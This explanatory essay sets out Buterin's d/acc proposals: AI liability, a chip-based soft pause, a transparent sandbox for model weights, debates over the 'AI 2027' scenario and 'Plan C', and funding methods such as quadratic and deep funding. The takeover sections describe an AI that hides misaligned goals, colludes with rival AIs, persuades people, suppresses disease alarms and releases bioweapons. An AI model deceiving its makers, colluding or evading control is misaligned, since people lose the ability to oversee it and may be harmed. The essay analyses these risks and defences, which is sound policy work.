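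The milder of his two proposals is liability, which lets victims sue for damage AI causes. Courts can apply it to almost any kind of AI, so it should stay useful longer than a threshold. The difficult question is whom the victims should sue.

Buterin would place liability on users first, because they decide what the AI does. Users who might have to pay for an accident will want products that follow their instructions closely. That gives companies a reason to build what he calls "mecha suits for the human mind" (a mecha is a giant robot that a pilot wears and controls) rather than AI that pursues goals by itself. Placing liability on users also makes nervous developers less likely to close their code, check every customer's identity or refuse to serve whole regions of the world.

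One objection to making only users liable is that some are anonymous or too poor to pay for a disaster. Buterin replies that an AI company's average customer is neither, but he accepts that somebody with money needs a reason to be careful. He therefore finds it reasonable to also hold developers and deployers liable, deployers being the businesses that offer AI as a service. Liability is harder to apply to developers of open-source models, who can't control what happens after release. He suggests treating liability as a tax on control. People could build things they don't control, but if they keep control, they would have to use perhaps 20 percent of it for purposes set by law.

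His most original suggestion is to make people liable for equipment that an AI takes over. If an AI broke into a laboratory and used its machines to make a pathogen, the victims could sue the laboratory for poor security. A business that ignores software updates to save money could have to pay damages, and its insurer would probably ask about updates before selling it a policy. Security would become an ordinary business expense, which could spread d/acc's defenses much faster than donations can. Buterin also cites Taiwan's experiments with liability for false advertising as a way to encourage info defense.

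Liability works poorly for the largest disasters because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $10 billion has an AI with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. The company's expected payment is at most $10 million, so liability gives it at most a thousandth of the incentive that the danger justifies. Compulsory insurance would help, but no insurer could cover a global catastrophe, and nobody can sue after human extinction. Liability is therefore a good way to get companies to secure their equipment in advance, but it would do little to deter someone from building a dangerous superintelligence.

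### The soft pause

If Buterin became convinced that liability was too weak, he would support creating the ability to impose a soft pause, which would cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. Governments would use it if AI close to superintelligence began doing things that risked catastrophe. He thinks a year of emergency effort during the pause could easily achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

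Governments could require owners to register their AI hardware and prove where it is. Buterin also describes a more advanced version that relies on cryptography:

1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip in every piece of industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices.
2. Each week, three major international bodies publish digital signatures. At least one of the three has no connection to any military.
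3. The trusted chip looks for all three signatures. If it finds them, the hardware runs for another week. If any is missing, the hardware stops.

The signatures aren't tied to a particular machine, so the same three unlock every machine in the world, and a government could not keep its own data centers running while the others were off. Buterin adds that the chips could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, which would stop the three bodies from secretly passing them to a favored user.

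This design addresses Buterin's worry about military exemptions unusually well. Random inspections could check that the hardware contains the chip, and the nuisance of connecting every week would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to laptops. Buterin would rather limit everyone equally. He contrasts the design with US export controls, which assume that one side is trustworthy, and with former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win a decisive lead in AI and then make China accept limits.

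The scheme still gives three organizations great power. The hardware needs all three signatures, so any one organization can stop most of the world's AI by not signing, whether because of a real emergency, a political dispute or a hacked computer. Requiring only two signatures would prevent that, but it would also let two organizations overrule the one that had noticed a danger.

### How much time a pause would buy

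If the world's computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year, a *k*-fold cut undoes log *k* / log *g* years of growth. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling about every seven months, or growing roughly 3.3-fold a year. The table also includes a slower and a faster rate.

| Growth in computing power per year | Years undone by a 90% cut (10-fold) | Years undone by a 99% cut (100-fold) |
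|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 3.3-fold | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 5-fold | 1.4 | 2.9 |

At Epoch AI's rate, a soft pause would undo about two to four years of growth in computing power. It would not undo improvements in algorithms, and researchers would keep making them. If better algorithms tripled what each chip could do every year, then after two years AI developers would have 90 percent of their original effective computing power with a 10-fold cut, but only 9 percent with a 100-fold cut. Research on algorithms also needs computing power, so it would probably slow down too, but there is still a strong case for aiming at a 99 percent cut.

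The world would have to wait years before it could use the pause, because existing hardware doesn't contain the trusted chip. If every new industrial machine had one from a certain date, and total computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, older machines would still provide 30 percent of it after one year. The switch could cut computing power by 90 percent only after about two years, and by 99 percent after nearly four, unless owners retired or modified their old machines. Governments would first have to negotiate the agreement, and engineers would have to design a chip that a hostile state couldn't disable. These delays are a serious problem for a plan meant to help if superintelligence is five years away.

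A pause would also stop the AI that defenders use to repair software and design vaccines. Only machines without the trusted chip would keep running, and nothing in the scheme would direct them to defense. People would therefore have to do most of the defensive work during Buterin's emergency year, with much less help from AI than the year before.

Buterin calls liability and the soft pause temporary stopgaps. His rule of thumb is that anything possible on a supercomputer today will probably be possible on a laptop in five years. That is about right for running a finished AI model but probably too fast for training one. If an industrial chip does the work of 20 laptops, running a model that needs 100 chips would take 2,000 laptops, and training it on 100,000 chips would take the equivalent of 2 million. In the image-recognition example from Pilz and colleagues, costs fell nearly fourfold a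 year. At that rate, one laptop could run the model after about five and a half years but could repeat the training only after more than ten. Either way, a control that deliberately exempts laptops will eventually stop working.

### Three ways an AI might take over

A pause is therefore useful only if people build something lasting before it ends. To decide what to build, Buterin asks how an AI would take over the world and matches each method to one of his domains. If it would hack our computers, we need cyber defense; if it would create a "super-plague", bio defense; and if it would persuade us to trust it or to distrust one another, info defense.

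Defenses such as air filters and bug fixes are relevant to superintelligence because they work whatever the AI's goals are. They also protect against human attackers, so the money spent on them isn't wasted if superintelligence comes late or turns out to be friendly. But all three defenses are far from ready.

Persuasion may be the hardest of the three to defend against. A developer can easily measure whether a conversation changed someone's mind and train an AI to do it more often. It is much harder to measure whether the person ended up with a better-founded belief, which makes it harder to train an AI that protects people from being misled.

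The list leaves out at least two routes. An AI could use physical force, through drones or robots, and Buterin's domain of physical defense doesn't appear among the three answers. People could also give an AI control voluntarily, because it runs companies and armies better than they do. In that case there is no attack for a defense to stop. Buterin's preference for AI that works as a tool under close human direction is a partial answer, but a company or army that insists on human direction may lose to a competitor that doesn't.

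### Buterin's answer to "AI 2027"

In July 2025 Buterin applied this thinking to "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its darker ending, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent while hiding that its goals differ from those its makers intended. American and Chinese AIs secretly cooperate and direct robots to build a vast new economy. In 2030 the AI releases about a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons, and drones kill most of the survivors.

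Buterin mainly objected that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. He argued that a civilization that can cover the land with robot factories in a few years could also clean its indoor air and watch constantly for new pathogens. He also argued that better tools for finding bugs should eventually favor the people who write the software, and that people facing a superhuman persuader could have AI assistants of their own. He concluded that the scenario made doom look much too easy, though he didn't claim that any of these defenses would certainly work.

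The scenario could be defended by pointing out that its AI waits to attack until governments and companies have put it in charge of their laboratories, factories and weapons, so it doesn't face a world full of independent defenders. An ordinary air filter would still trap particles in that world. But an AI that runs the disease sensors could suppress the alarm, and one that runs the vaccine factories could stop production. Defenses help against such an AI only if people can operate them without it.

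The speed of progress matters as well. If the best AI becomes *g* times as capable each year and the defenders' AI is *L* years behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of *g* to the power *L*. With fourfold progress a year, a six-month lag leaves the defenders at half the leader's capability. If AI research automates itself and progress rises to a hundredfold a year, the same lag leaves them at a tenth. These numbers are only illustrative, because capability is hard to measure, but they help explain the disagreement. Buterin expects useful technology to spread while there is still time to use it, whereas Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe progress so fast that a short delay is decisive.

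Buterin concludes that if defenders have a real chance, the world has less reason to bet everything on one well-meaning company or country reaching superintelligence first. He argues that it should put more effort into spreading defenses to everyone else.

### Whether defense has to work everywhere

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) challenges d/acc more directly. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. They compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and place defensive acceleration under "Light-Touch", in which private companies continue much as they do now and governments intervene little.

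Barnett and Scher expect powerful AI to reach terrorists eventually in such a world. Threats of retaliation don't deter an attacker who is willing to die, so defenders have to physically stop every kind of attack that could cause a catastrophe. The defenses must also arrive quickly and keep working as AI improves the weapons. Barnett and Scher call it "reckless" to rely on defenses doing all of this, and they think attack will likely stay much easier than defense for biological weapons. They rate the Light-Touch world as high-risk for both misuse and loss of control over AI.

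Barnett and Scher's requirement that defense succeed in every relevant domain resembles Wei Dai's objection about a single field that favors attackers. They may be somewhat too pessimistic about biology, since they don't examine clean air, which works against many airborne pathogens at once. But they correctly argue that someone who relies on defense alone has to be right about every future weapon, including those nobody has thought of.

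They do accept that defensive acceleration could prevent some disasters, and suggest ways to strengthen it. Governments could control the supply of dangerous materials and monitor orders for DNA. They could even use AI to watch for threats and then erase its memory, so that it would keep no record of innocent people's lives. Each measure would probably make defense more effective, but would also require more central control than Buterin likes.

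Barnett and Scher prefer what they call an Off Switch, the technical and legal machinery to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. This is close to Buterin's soft pause, since both would build the ability to stop before anyone decides to use it, largely by controlling specialized chips. But Buterin wants a year or two in which to build defenses, while Barnett and Scher want a halt that lasts until researchers can justify confidence that AI is safe, which they think could take decades. If they are right about how hard alignment is, Buterin's pause will end much too soon. But a halt lasting decades would have to hold as computing gets steadily cheaper, and the laptop calculation shows how difficult that would be. Barnett and Scher describe their preferred scenario as difficult to carry out and not a complete strategy.

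### The argument over "Plan C"

By November 2026 Buterin was arguing with Scott Alexander, a writer he had admired since he was a teenager. Alexander had published a post against an idea he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Its supporters want people at companies building potentially world-ending AI to stop and tell the public why. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alexander's definition, under which companies and countries, as well as individual employees, should stop even if they expect their rivals to continue.

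Alexander divides the alternatives into Plan A, a global pause, and Plan C, which is what happens without one. He prefers Plan A but thinks it will probably fail, so he believes much of humanity's chance of survival depends on Plan C going well. As Buterin summarizes it, the AI companies that care most about alignment would race to extend their lead, then pause together just before AI became dangerously superintelligent. They would put all their effort into making one system safe and release it at the last moment before less careful companies caught up. If the most careful employees resign now, the less careful companies are more likely to be ahead when AI nears dangerous superintelligence.

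Buterin thinks this is in practice the same as a cruder plan for American dominance. In both, a group decides that it is good and that powerful AI is dangerous, and concludes that it must build the AI first. He responds with Alexander's own distinction, from an essay in the 2010s, between asymmetric and symmetric weapons. Asymmetric weapons, such as logical debate, work better for people who are right, while symmetric ones, such as violence, work equally well for anyone. Buterin argues that racing for superintelligence is a symmetric weapon, because every company can believe it deserves to win. His rule for d/acc, that a tool should work better for protecting than for destroying, applies much the same distinction to technology.

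According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he also thinks that if several companies adopted Plan C, each would begin to see faster work or weaker safeguards at the others as a threat. Each company would become more secretive and trust fewer people. The companies' plans to share the wealth afterward mostly concern their own countries, and people elsewhere would have no enforceable claim to it.

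Alexander replied that he had never opposed cooperation. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the reply, in which he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He objects only to surrendering alone if both fail. Similarly, he hates war but would not ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army.

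Pace offers a different comparison, in which a drug cartel in Mexico is preparing to overthrow the government. In response, a group of citizens raises a militia to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartel and restore democracy afterward. Pace doubts that the government should reward the citizens' militia.

The two comparisons differ in whether the better side's victory is dangerous in itself. Ukraine's army wouldn't threaten humanity by winning, but a careful AI company might if it built a superintelligence it couldn't control. Alexander's comparison will seem fairer to someone who thinks a careful company would probably succeed at alignment, and Pace's to someone who thinks it would probably fail.

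Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. A company could stop its research on more capable AI, move those employees to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else followed. It could define the pause in terms of its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with its rivals. This middle course would risk some of the company's lead without giving it all up. But it would be hard to decide when the attempt had failed, since competitors might promise to stop and then delay.

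### What Buterin would do instead

In the last part of his essay, Buterin considers how he would pursue AI safety if he were more convinced that superintelligence was near and more worried about open-weight models, but kept the ethics he had learned from Alexander. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. EconoTimes reports that one of the essay's ideas is a "transparent sandbox", which would physically divide a model's weights between jurisdictions so that no organization held the complete set.

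One way to do this would be to give data centers on three continents a third of the model each. Every step of the model's work would then pass through all three, and any of them could stop it. This applies the principle of the three signatures to a single AI. It would be slow, because a signal takes at least an eighth of a second to travel by cable between New York, London and Tokyo and back. A model that made the trip for every word or part of a word could produce no more than about eight of them a second in each conversation. That speed would be acceptable for studying a dangerous system, but a company in a race would hate it. The arrangement would also have to begin during training, since a developer who has held all the weights even once could have kept a copy.

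Buterin's other proposals are closer to the rest of d/acc. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) lists widely distributed defenses, cryptographic checks, cross-border oversight and public access to models. He presents SURA as one option for employees who think their work is too dangerous, along with moving to work that purely benefits society or leaving the field quietly.

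Public access to models fits poorly with a sandbox in which no one holds all the weights. Buterin is sympathetic to open-weight developers in China and elsewhere because they reduce everyone's dependence on a few closed companies and can supply tools for defense. danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open-weight models, agrees in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that they are not the most urgent danger. danielms argues that these models are too far behind closed models to start improving themselves and that their developers lack the necessary computing power. This argument also weakens Buterin's case for open-weight models as a defense, because models too far behind to be dangerous may also be too far behind to protect people from the closed ones.

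### The premises that divide them

Buterin and Alexander both think superintelligence could be catastrophic, and both would welcome a pause that applied to everyone. Their disagreement over what to do without such a pause depends largely on how likely Plan C is to work and how much SURA would damage it.

Suppose that a global pause would certainly save humanity and has a 10 percent chance of happening, and that without a pause, Plan C would succeed half the time. The total chance of survival is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50, or 55 percent. If public resignations raise the chance of a pause to 15 percent, the total improves only if Plan C's chance of success falls by less than about three percentage points. Losing careful employees could easily lower it by more than that. But if Plan C had only a 5 percent chance of success, the resignations would be worthwhile even if they reduced that chance to zero,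 because the total would rise from 14.5 to 15 percent.

Alexander's position is therefore reasonable for someone who thinks a careful company has a good chance of solving alignment in a hurry. Mowshowitz, who mostly disagrees with him, says Alexander's strongest point is the need to plan for Plan A's failure. But Mowshowitz also expects reasonable forms of SURA to help Plan C slightly, perhaps because resignations put pressure on the companies that remain. If so, the two plans don't conflict in the way Alexander fears.

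Buterin gives Plan C a lower chance because so many things have to go right. It must be possible to align a superintelligence, and to do so within the time the lead provides. The leading company must keep its commitments under intense pressure, and its rivals must cooperate after falling behind. If each of these four had an independent 70 percent chance, the chance of all four happening would be only 24 percent. But d/acc's defenses also have to arrive in time, reach most people and hold against a superintelligence that somebody else may build. Buterin's criticism of Plan C is persuasive, but it doesn't show that distributed defense would do better on a three-year schedule.

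The two also differ over a moral question that probabilities can't settle. Buterin thinks people should follow rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them, and a rule that lets every confident group race for decisive power fails that test. Alexander answers that a person who has tried to cooperate and failed may still support the less dangerous side. Even someone who shares Buterin's principle might make an exception to prevent extinction, but every group in the race could use the same justification.

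Both men's first choice needs verification technology that isn't ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, explains in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that countries can't yet check what computations a rival's data centers are running. A treaty to pause AI training today would probably mean shutting the data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centers restart for permitted work, which would make a treaty cheaper and easier to accept. They would also remove the soft pause's worst drawback, because defenders could keep using AI to repair software and design vaccines during the pause.

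## Who pays for d/acc and who builds it

Verification tools, like most of the defenses on Buterin's map, need money long before anyone can sell them. Much of what Buterin has given to such work came from Shiba Inu, a dog-themed cryptocurrency. Its creators sent him half of all the coins in early 2021 as a marketing stunt, according to The Defiant's *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics*. The price then rose so far that his coins were worth billions of dollars on paper.

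### From Shiba Inu to Balvi and Kanro

In May 2021, during a severe wave of Covid in India, Buterin sent more than 50 trillion of the coins to CryptoRelief. Sandeep Nailwal, a co-founder of the blockchain company Polygon, had started this relief fund a few weeks earlier. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?*, valued the gift, which included some similar coins, at about $1.2 billion. Selling that many coins at once would have driven down the price, so the fund was always going to raise less than that. Buterin destroyed about 90 percent of the coins he had left, worth more than $6 billion on paper.

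He gave another share of the windfall, the largest, to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI and other powerful technologies. An article reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC puts this donation at $500 million. In March 2026 Buterin said he supported some of the institute's recent moves but was concerned about its shift toward large-scale political action, which his donation partly funds. He puts open-source defensive technology ahead of regulation.

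In January 2022 CryptoRelief returned $100 million from India to Buterin, who could then direct the money himself. CoinDesk's *Buterin to Use Returned $100M From SHIB Donation for COVID Projects Worldwide* (2022) quotes Nailwal's reason, that a "non-Indian" could quickly fund high-risk, high-reward projects. Buterin co-founded a new organization, Balvi, to spend it. In 2023 CryptoRelief granted him another $90 million for Covid research, as Blockworks' *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research* reports, and he added $10 million of his own, bringing the total to $200 million.

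The Defiant reports that projects supported by the 2023 money must open-source as much of their research "as is viable", which is looser than the open-source requirement people often attribute to these funds. Under that wording, the funder and the recipient decide how much a company can open-source. Some recipients are fully open. RaDVaC lets anyone copy its vaccine design, and the University of California San Diego will make everything its grant pays for public, according to BestColleges' *Ethereum Founder Donates $15M in Cryptocurrency to UC San Diego*. Other recipients are businesses, and Buterin wrote in 2025 that several Balvi grantees were building successful companies on open source.

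### Where the money went

Balvi announced its first grants in May 2022. BlockTempo (2022) reported that they totaled about $6.5 million, including $2.5 million for RaDVaC and $3 million for patient-led research into long Covid. A later batch funded cleaner air in Arizona schools, a carbon dioxide tracking app, tests, masks and software for analyzing outbreaks, according to Gfinity Esports' *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB donation funds Long Covid research, masks and more*.

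The larger grants went to universities and research groups. In September 2022 the PolyBio Research Foundation, which studies whether the Covid virus persists in the body, started a long Covid program with $15 million from Balvi (Solve M.E., *$15 Million Long Covid Research Venture Has Roots in Solve M.E*). Philanthropic People's *Vitalik Buterin puts money against disease* (2023) lists $5.3 million to the University of New South Wales for early detection of outbreaks and $9 million to the University of Maryland for affordable ways to clean indoor air. In March 2023 Balvi gave UC San Diego $15 million for a new institute on airborne disease and pollution (Times of San Diego, 2023).

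Kanro, a second fund that Buterin set up, has continued the work on long Covid. It gave PolyBio Research Foundation (2023) another $15 million in November 2023 for the second phase of its research and clinical trials. In April 2024 it gave $250,000 to The Sick Times (2024), a nonprofit newsroom that covers long Covid and the continuing pandemic.

| Purpose | Individual gifts with reported amounts | Total | Share |
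|---|---|---|---|
| Long Covid | $3m, $15m, $15m, $0.25m | $33.25m | 51% |
| Clean air and airborne disease | $9m, $15m | $24m | 37% |
| Early detection | $5.3m | $5.3m | 8% |
| Vaccines | $2.5m | $2.5m | 4% |

These gifts add up to about $65 million, a third of the $200 million. The shares could change a great deal if the rest became known. For example, Balvi also supported the Indian vaccine company PopVax, but the table has no figure for that.

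The only public accounts for either fund appear to be a wallet's transfers on the Ethereum blockchain, which show amounts and addresses but not what a payment was for or why one applicant succeeded and another didn't. The press has also struggled to track the giving. Philanthropic People put Balvi's total before the San Diego grant at a little over $15 million, but the gifts others had already reported come to about $36 million. A fund that asks its grantees to be open could easily publish a full list of its own grants.

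All of this is bio defense. Buterin's known gifts to cyber defense came later and mostly from his own ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. In November 2025 he gave 128 ether each, then worth nearly $400,000, to the private messaging apps Session and SimpleX. On January 30, 2026, he announced he had withdrawn 16,384 ether, then about $45 million, to spend over several years on open and verifiable hardware and software. The Ethereum Foundation was cutting its spending, and he said he was taking on work it might once have paid for. The plan covers operating systems, secure chips, communication tools and some health technology. Because it is a commitment to spend ether, its dollar value moves with ether's price.

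Companies have paid for most of the info defense and physical defense in use. X's owner runs Community Notes, and SpaceX built Starlink. Defenses that can charge fees attract much more money than those that can't. Buterin joined a group of investors in the prediction market Polymarket in 2024, and in October 2025 the owner of the New York Stock Exchange agreed to invest up to $2 billion in it, ten times the known funding of Balvi and Kanro combined.

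### Temporary towns and conferences

Many people who build d/acc tools met at Zuzalu, a temporary community that Buterin started in Montenegro. About 200 people lived there for two months in the spring of 2023, and visitors came for shorter stays. They held sessions on cryptography, longevity, biotechnology, AI and new forms of government. Residents could use a digital passport based on zero-knowledge proofs to show they were residents without giving their names.

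Others copied the format. One of the best-known offshoots, Edge City, held a gathering in Chiang Mai, Thailand, in the fall of 2024. People there tried Cursive, an app that found interests two users shared without revealing their other interests. The app used fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it.

Buterin thinks such communities make good test beds because their members like trying new things and share d/acc's values. Many info and bio defenses also work only if a group adopts them together. One person gains little from a messaging app that none of her friends use, but 200 people living in one place can all start on the same day. However, the residents are unusually patient with unfinished software, so a tool that works at Zuzalu may still fail in a hospital whose staff didn't ask for it.

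The first large event devoted to d/acc was the day of talks at Devcon in November 2024. Buterin was most pleased that specialists from distant fields took an interest in one another's work. This is an organizer's impression of his own event, but contact between fields is useful where one depends on another, as some medical research depends on privacy tools.

Groups outside Ethereum have since used the name. Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research competitions on AI safety, held a hackathon on defensive acceleration in November 2025. Members of Gitcoin's forum have discussed a d/acc funding initiative for 2026, and Owocki's directory of projects came out the same year. Events like these are cheap and bring in new people, but they don't pay anyone's salary for the years it takes to finish a product.

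### The startup version

Entrepreneurs First, a London-based investor, supports people before they have a company or even an idea for one. Its co-founder Matt Clifford led the preparations for the British government's 2023 AI safety summit. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) announced a program, starting that September, for founders of defensive technology companies. He wrote that governments can "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating a dangerous technology, or people can "strengthen the shield" by building better defenses against it.

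Founders received a stipend for 12 weeks while they looked for partners and tested ideas. Entrepreneurs First could then invest $125,000 for 8 percent of a company, which values the company at about $1.56 million. It would add another $125,000 that turned into shares later, on terms as good as those any similar investor received. Founders then spent 12 more weeks preparing to raise money elsewhere. The advisers included Eric Schmidt, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Kate Bingham, who had chaired Britain's Vaccine Taskforce.

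Clifford recommended Buterin's 2023 essay and quoted its passage about choosing the direction of technology, but he did not adopt the requirement to spread power. His announcement sets no condition about decentralization or open source, and the terms offered founders no reward for pursuing decentralization. A company that sold a secret surveillance system to one government could have met the stated criteria. In the announcement, Clifford mentions missile defense with approval and asks what tools governments will need against terrorists with much stronger hacking abilities. Some of his other themes are closer to Buterin's, such as extending Community Notes to more of the internet and preserving human agency in a world of powerful AI.

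The investment terms probably encouraged startups to patent their technology or build closed platforms. An investor with 8 percent of a company profits if the company becomes valuable, and owning a patent or a closed platform is a common way to become valuable. Microsoft offered the startups up to $350,000 each in cloud credits, more than the $250,000 in cash from Entrepreneurs First, and described itself as their exclusive cloud partner. Starting out on one company's cloud fits poorly with the movement's concern about choke points, though it doesn't make a product centralized, since a startup can move its software later.

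The program's results are hard to judge because there appears to be no public list of the def/acc companies. Outsiders therefore can't count how many worked on defense or how many published their designs. Clifford, who now leads international affairs at Anthropic, confirms on his website that he ran the program in 2024, but the companies he names there come from the whole history of Entrepreneurs First.

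### Why open defenses are hard to sell

Buterin argues that d/acc can't depend on startups alone. A business usually earns money by controlling something that customers need, and d/acc tries to leave as few points of control as possible. If one laboratory spends $50 million developing a vaccine and publishes the recipe, a rival can sell the same vaccine without recovering that cost. The recipe is a public good, meaning something valuable to many people with no natural way to charge them for it. Buterin observed in 2025 that the leading projects in vaccines, brain-computer interfaces, anti-aging medicine and hardware were all proprietary, and he thought this reduced public trust in them.

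Governments have traditionally funded public goods, but Buterin takes two objections to this seriously. One is that public goods have often been an excuse for heavy-handed central planning. The other is that committees give money to whatever sounds good and to people who know how to win favor. He has worked for years on funding rules that might avoid both problems.

### Quadratic funding

Buterin proposed quadratic funding in 2018 with the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. People give to the projects they like, and a matching fund adds more according to a formula. A project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts:

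total = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

| Gifts | Donors pay | Project receives | Matching fund pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gift of $100 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 4 gifts of $25 | $100 | $400 | $300 |
| 100 gifts of $1 | $100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |
| 1,000 gifts of $1 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $999,000 |

The formula corrects the underfunding of goods that many people share. Suppose 100 neighbors would each get one cent of benefit from every extra dollar spent on a park. Together they would gain a dollar, so the spending is just worthwhile, but no neighbor would give a dollar to gain a cent. Under quadratic funding, once each of them has given $1, one more cent from any of them raises the park's total by about a dollar. Each neighbor therefore has a reason to keep giving until an extra dollar for the park is worth only a cent to her, which is when the 100 neighbors together value that dollar at what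 it costs.

The proof assumes that the matching fund can pay the full match the formula calculates. Real funds have fixed budgets, so they scale the matches down to fit. If the last two projects in the table shared a fund of $100,000, the one with 1,000 supporters would get about $99,000 and the one with 100 would get about $1,000.

That arithmetic explains the complaint that quadratic funding becomes a popularity contest. Buterin accepts that project leaders put a lot of effort into campaigning, and that donors support the applications they see while ignoring the obscure software underneath. For example, popular Twitter accounts did well in an early Gitcoin round in January 2020, which matched donations from a $200,000 fund. Gitcoin has since limited how much of a fund any one project can take and divided its rounds by subject. By its own count, it has channeled more than $60 million to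 projects. This shows that the method can operate for years with real money, but not whether the money went to better projects than an ordinary committee would have chosen.

Cheating is a more basic problem. One person with $100 and 100 fake accounts can turn the first row of the table into the third and collect $9,900. Gitcoin responded by asking donors for evidence that they are real and distinct people. But identity checks don't stop bribery. Someone could give 100 real people $2 each, one dollar to donate and one to keep, and collect $9,900 for $200.

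Buterin's best reply comes from rewriting the total as the sum of the gifts plus 2√(*c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ) for every pair of donors. A hundred donors who give $1 each form 4,950 pairs, and at $2 a pair the matching fund pays the same $9,900. The fund is in effect paying for agreement between pairs of people. In 2019 he proposed paying less for a pair who keep supporting the same projects, since they may be friends, conspirators or one person with two accounts. Community Notes weighs agreement in a similar way. The change would also reduce matching money for honest communities, because members of a small town or a scientific field naturally support the same things.

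He has also promoted a system of secret donations in which donors can't prove where their money went, so someone who bribes them can't check whether they donated as agreed.

### Paying for results afterward

Retroactive funding pays projects for what they have already achieved, on the theory that people can agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be. Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum to make transactions cheaper, has run the largest trial. Its first round, in late 2021, gave $1 million to 58 projects. The third round, in January 2024, divided 30 million of the network's own tokens, then worth roughly $100 million, among 501 projects.

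Selected community members, known as badge holders, decided who had earned the money. With a small group of judges, public campaigning matters less, but Buterin points out that knowing a badge holder matters more. The workload made this worse, because judges who are short of time are likely to favor names they recognize. More than 600 projects applied to the third round, and spending ten minutes on each would have taken a judge more than 100 hours.

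In the fourth round, Optimism asked badge holders to vote on which measures of use should count, and a formula calculated each project's reward. This method made friendship matter less, but it favors work that produces countable transactions.

Retroactive funding is also hard to apply to defense, because success often means that nothing happened. If a pandemic never starts, nobody can count the people it would have harmed. Judges could reward something they can observe, such as the number of schools with clean air, but they would have to agree in advance that clean air prevents disease. Builders also need money to live on before the reward arrives. An investor could advance it in return for a share of the reward, but this works only if investors trust that a generous funding round will take place.

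### Deep funding

Buterin's newest method, deep funding, is meant to fund obscure work that popular votes overlook. In December 2024 he put up an initial $250,000 for the software Ethereum depends on.

Buterin observes that people are bad at judging large values. In one study, researchers asked people how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and the answers were all around $80. Deep funding therefore asks jurors only for comparisons, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. If jurors say that A contributed three times as much as B, and B twice as much as C, the shares are 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9.

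The answers form a dependency graph, a map of which projects rely on which others. Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to Ethereum, and jurors credit two programs equally, so each is assigned $50,000. The first keeps 60 percent and passes $20,000 to the software it uses, including $10,000 to a small code library. The second keeps 70 percent and passes on $15,000, including $10,000 to the same library. The library receives $20,000 in total, although no juror had to estimate its value to Ethereum or had heard of it before answering a question about one program.

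A large graph contains far more comparisons than any jury could make, so AI models fill in the rest. Anyone may enter a model. Jurors answer a small random sample of questions, and the system combines the models in the proportions that best match the jurors' answers. Buterin compares the open market of AIs to an engine and the humans to a steering wheel. Because the sample is small, jurors can spend a long time on each question, and a bribed juror can directly affect only a few answers.

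The design deals well with hidden software, but it reproduces its jurors' mistakes. If most jurors underrate security work, the winning models will learn to underrate it too, across the whole graph. A juror may also know the people behind both projects they're comparing. Random assignment makes it harder to help a friend on purpose, but it doesn't remove a prejudice the whole jury shares.

The method may also be hard to apply outside software. A program's code lists most of the other programs it uses, so a computer can draw much of the graph automatically. But a vaccine depends on decades of papers, animal studies, manufacturing skills and conversations that nobody recorded. Buterin hopes Ethereum can refine these methods on its own projects and then offer them to open science, but the first graph for an air filter or a vaccine would take a good deal of human judgment.

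### One donor

Buterin did not use any of these methods for his largest known d/acc gifts. When CryptoRelief returned the first $100 million, he said he would distribute it personally with help from scientific advisers. This was reasonable because speed mattered in a pandemic and a public vote might well have passed over research on building ventilation. But it means his own judgment, particularly about long Covid, has shaped the philanthropy of a movement that aims to spread power.

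His defenders can reply that a donor has much less power than a ruler. Scientists who dislike his terms can apply elsewhere, and once a recipient publishes a design, he can't take it back. Quadratic and retroactive funding are rules for dividing money, so they also depend on somebody to supply the matching funds. In Optimism's case, those funds came from a single network's treasury.

The dependence is most serious for recipients with no other source of money. PolyBio's first program was also promised further money by the Chan Soon-Shiong Family Foundation, and the grant directory Granted AI lists Balvi and another fund as supporters of PolyBio's current program. The Sick Times planned to cover general operations for 18 months with its grant, after which it would need new money. Buterin also could not easily replace a government that withdrew. The mRNA vaccine projects that the US health department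 began winding down in 2025 were worth about two and a half times all the money that had gone into his two rounds of Covid funding.

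## Which defenses should come first

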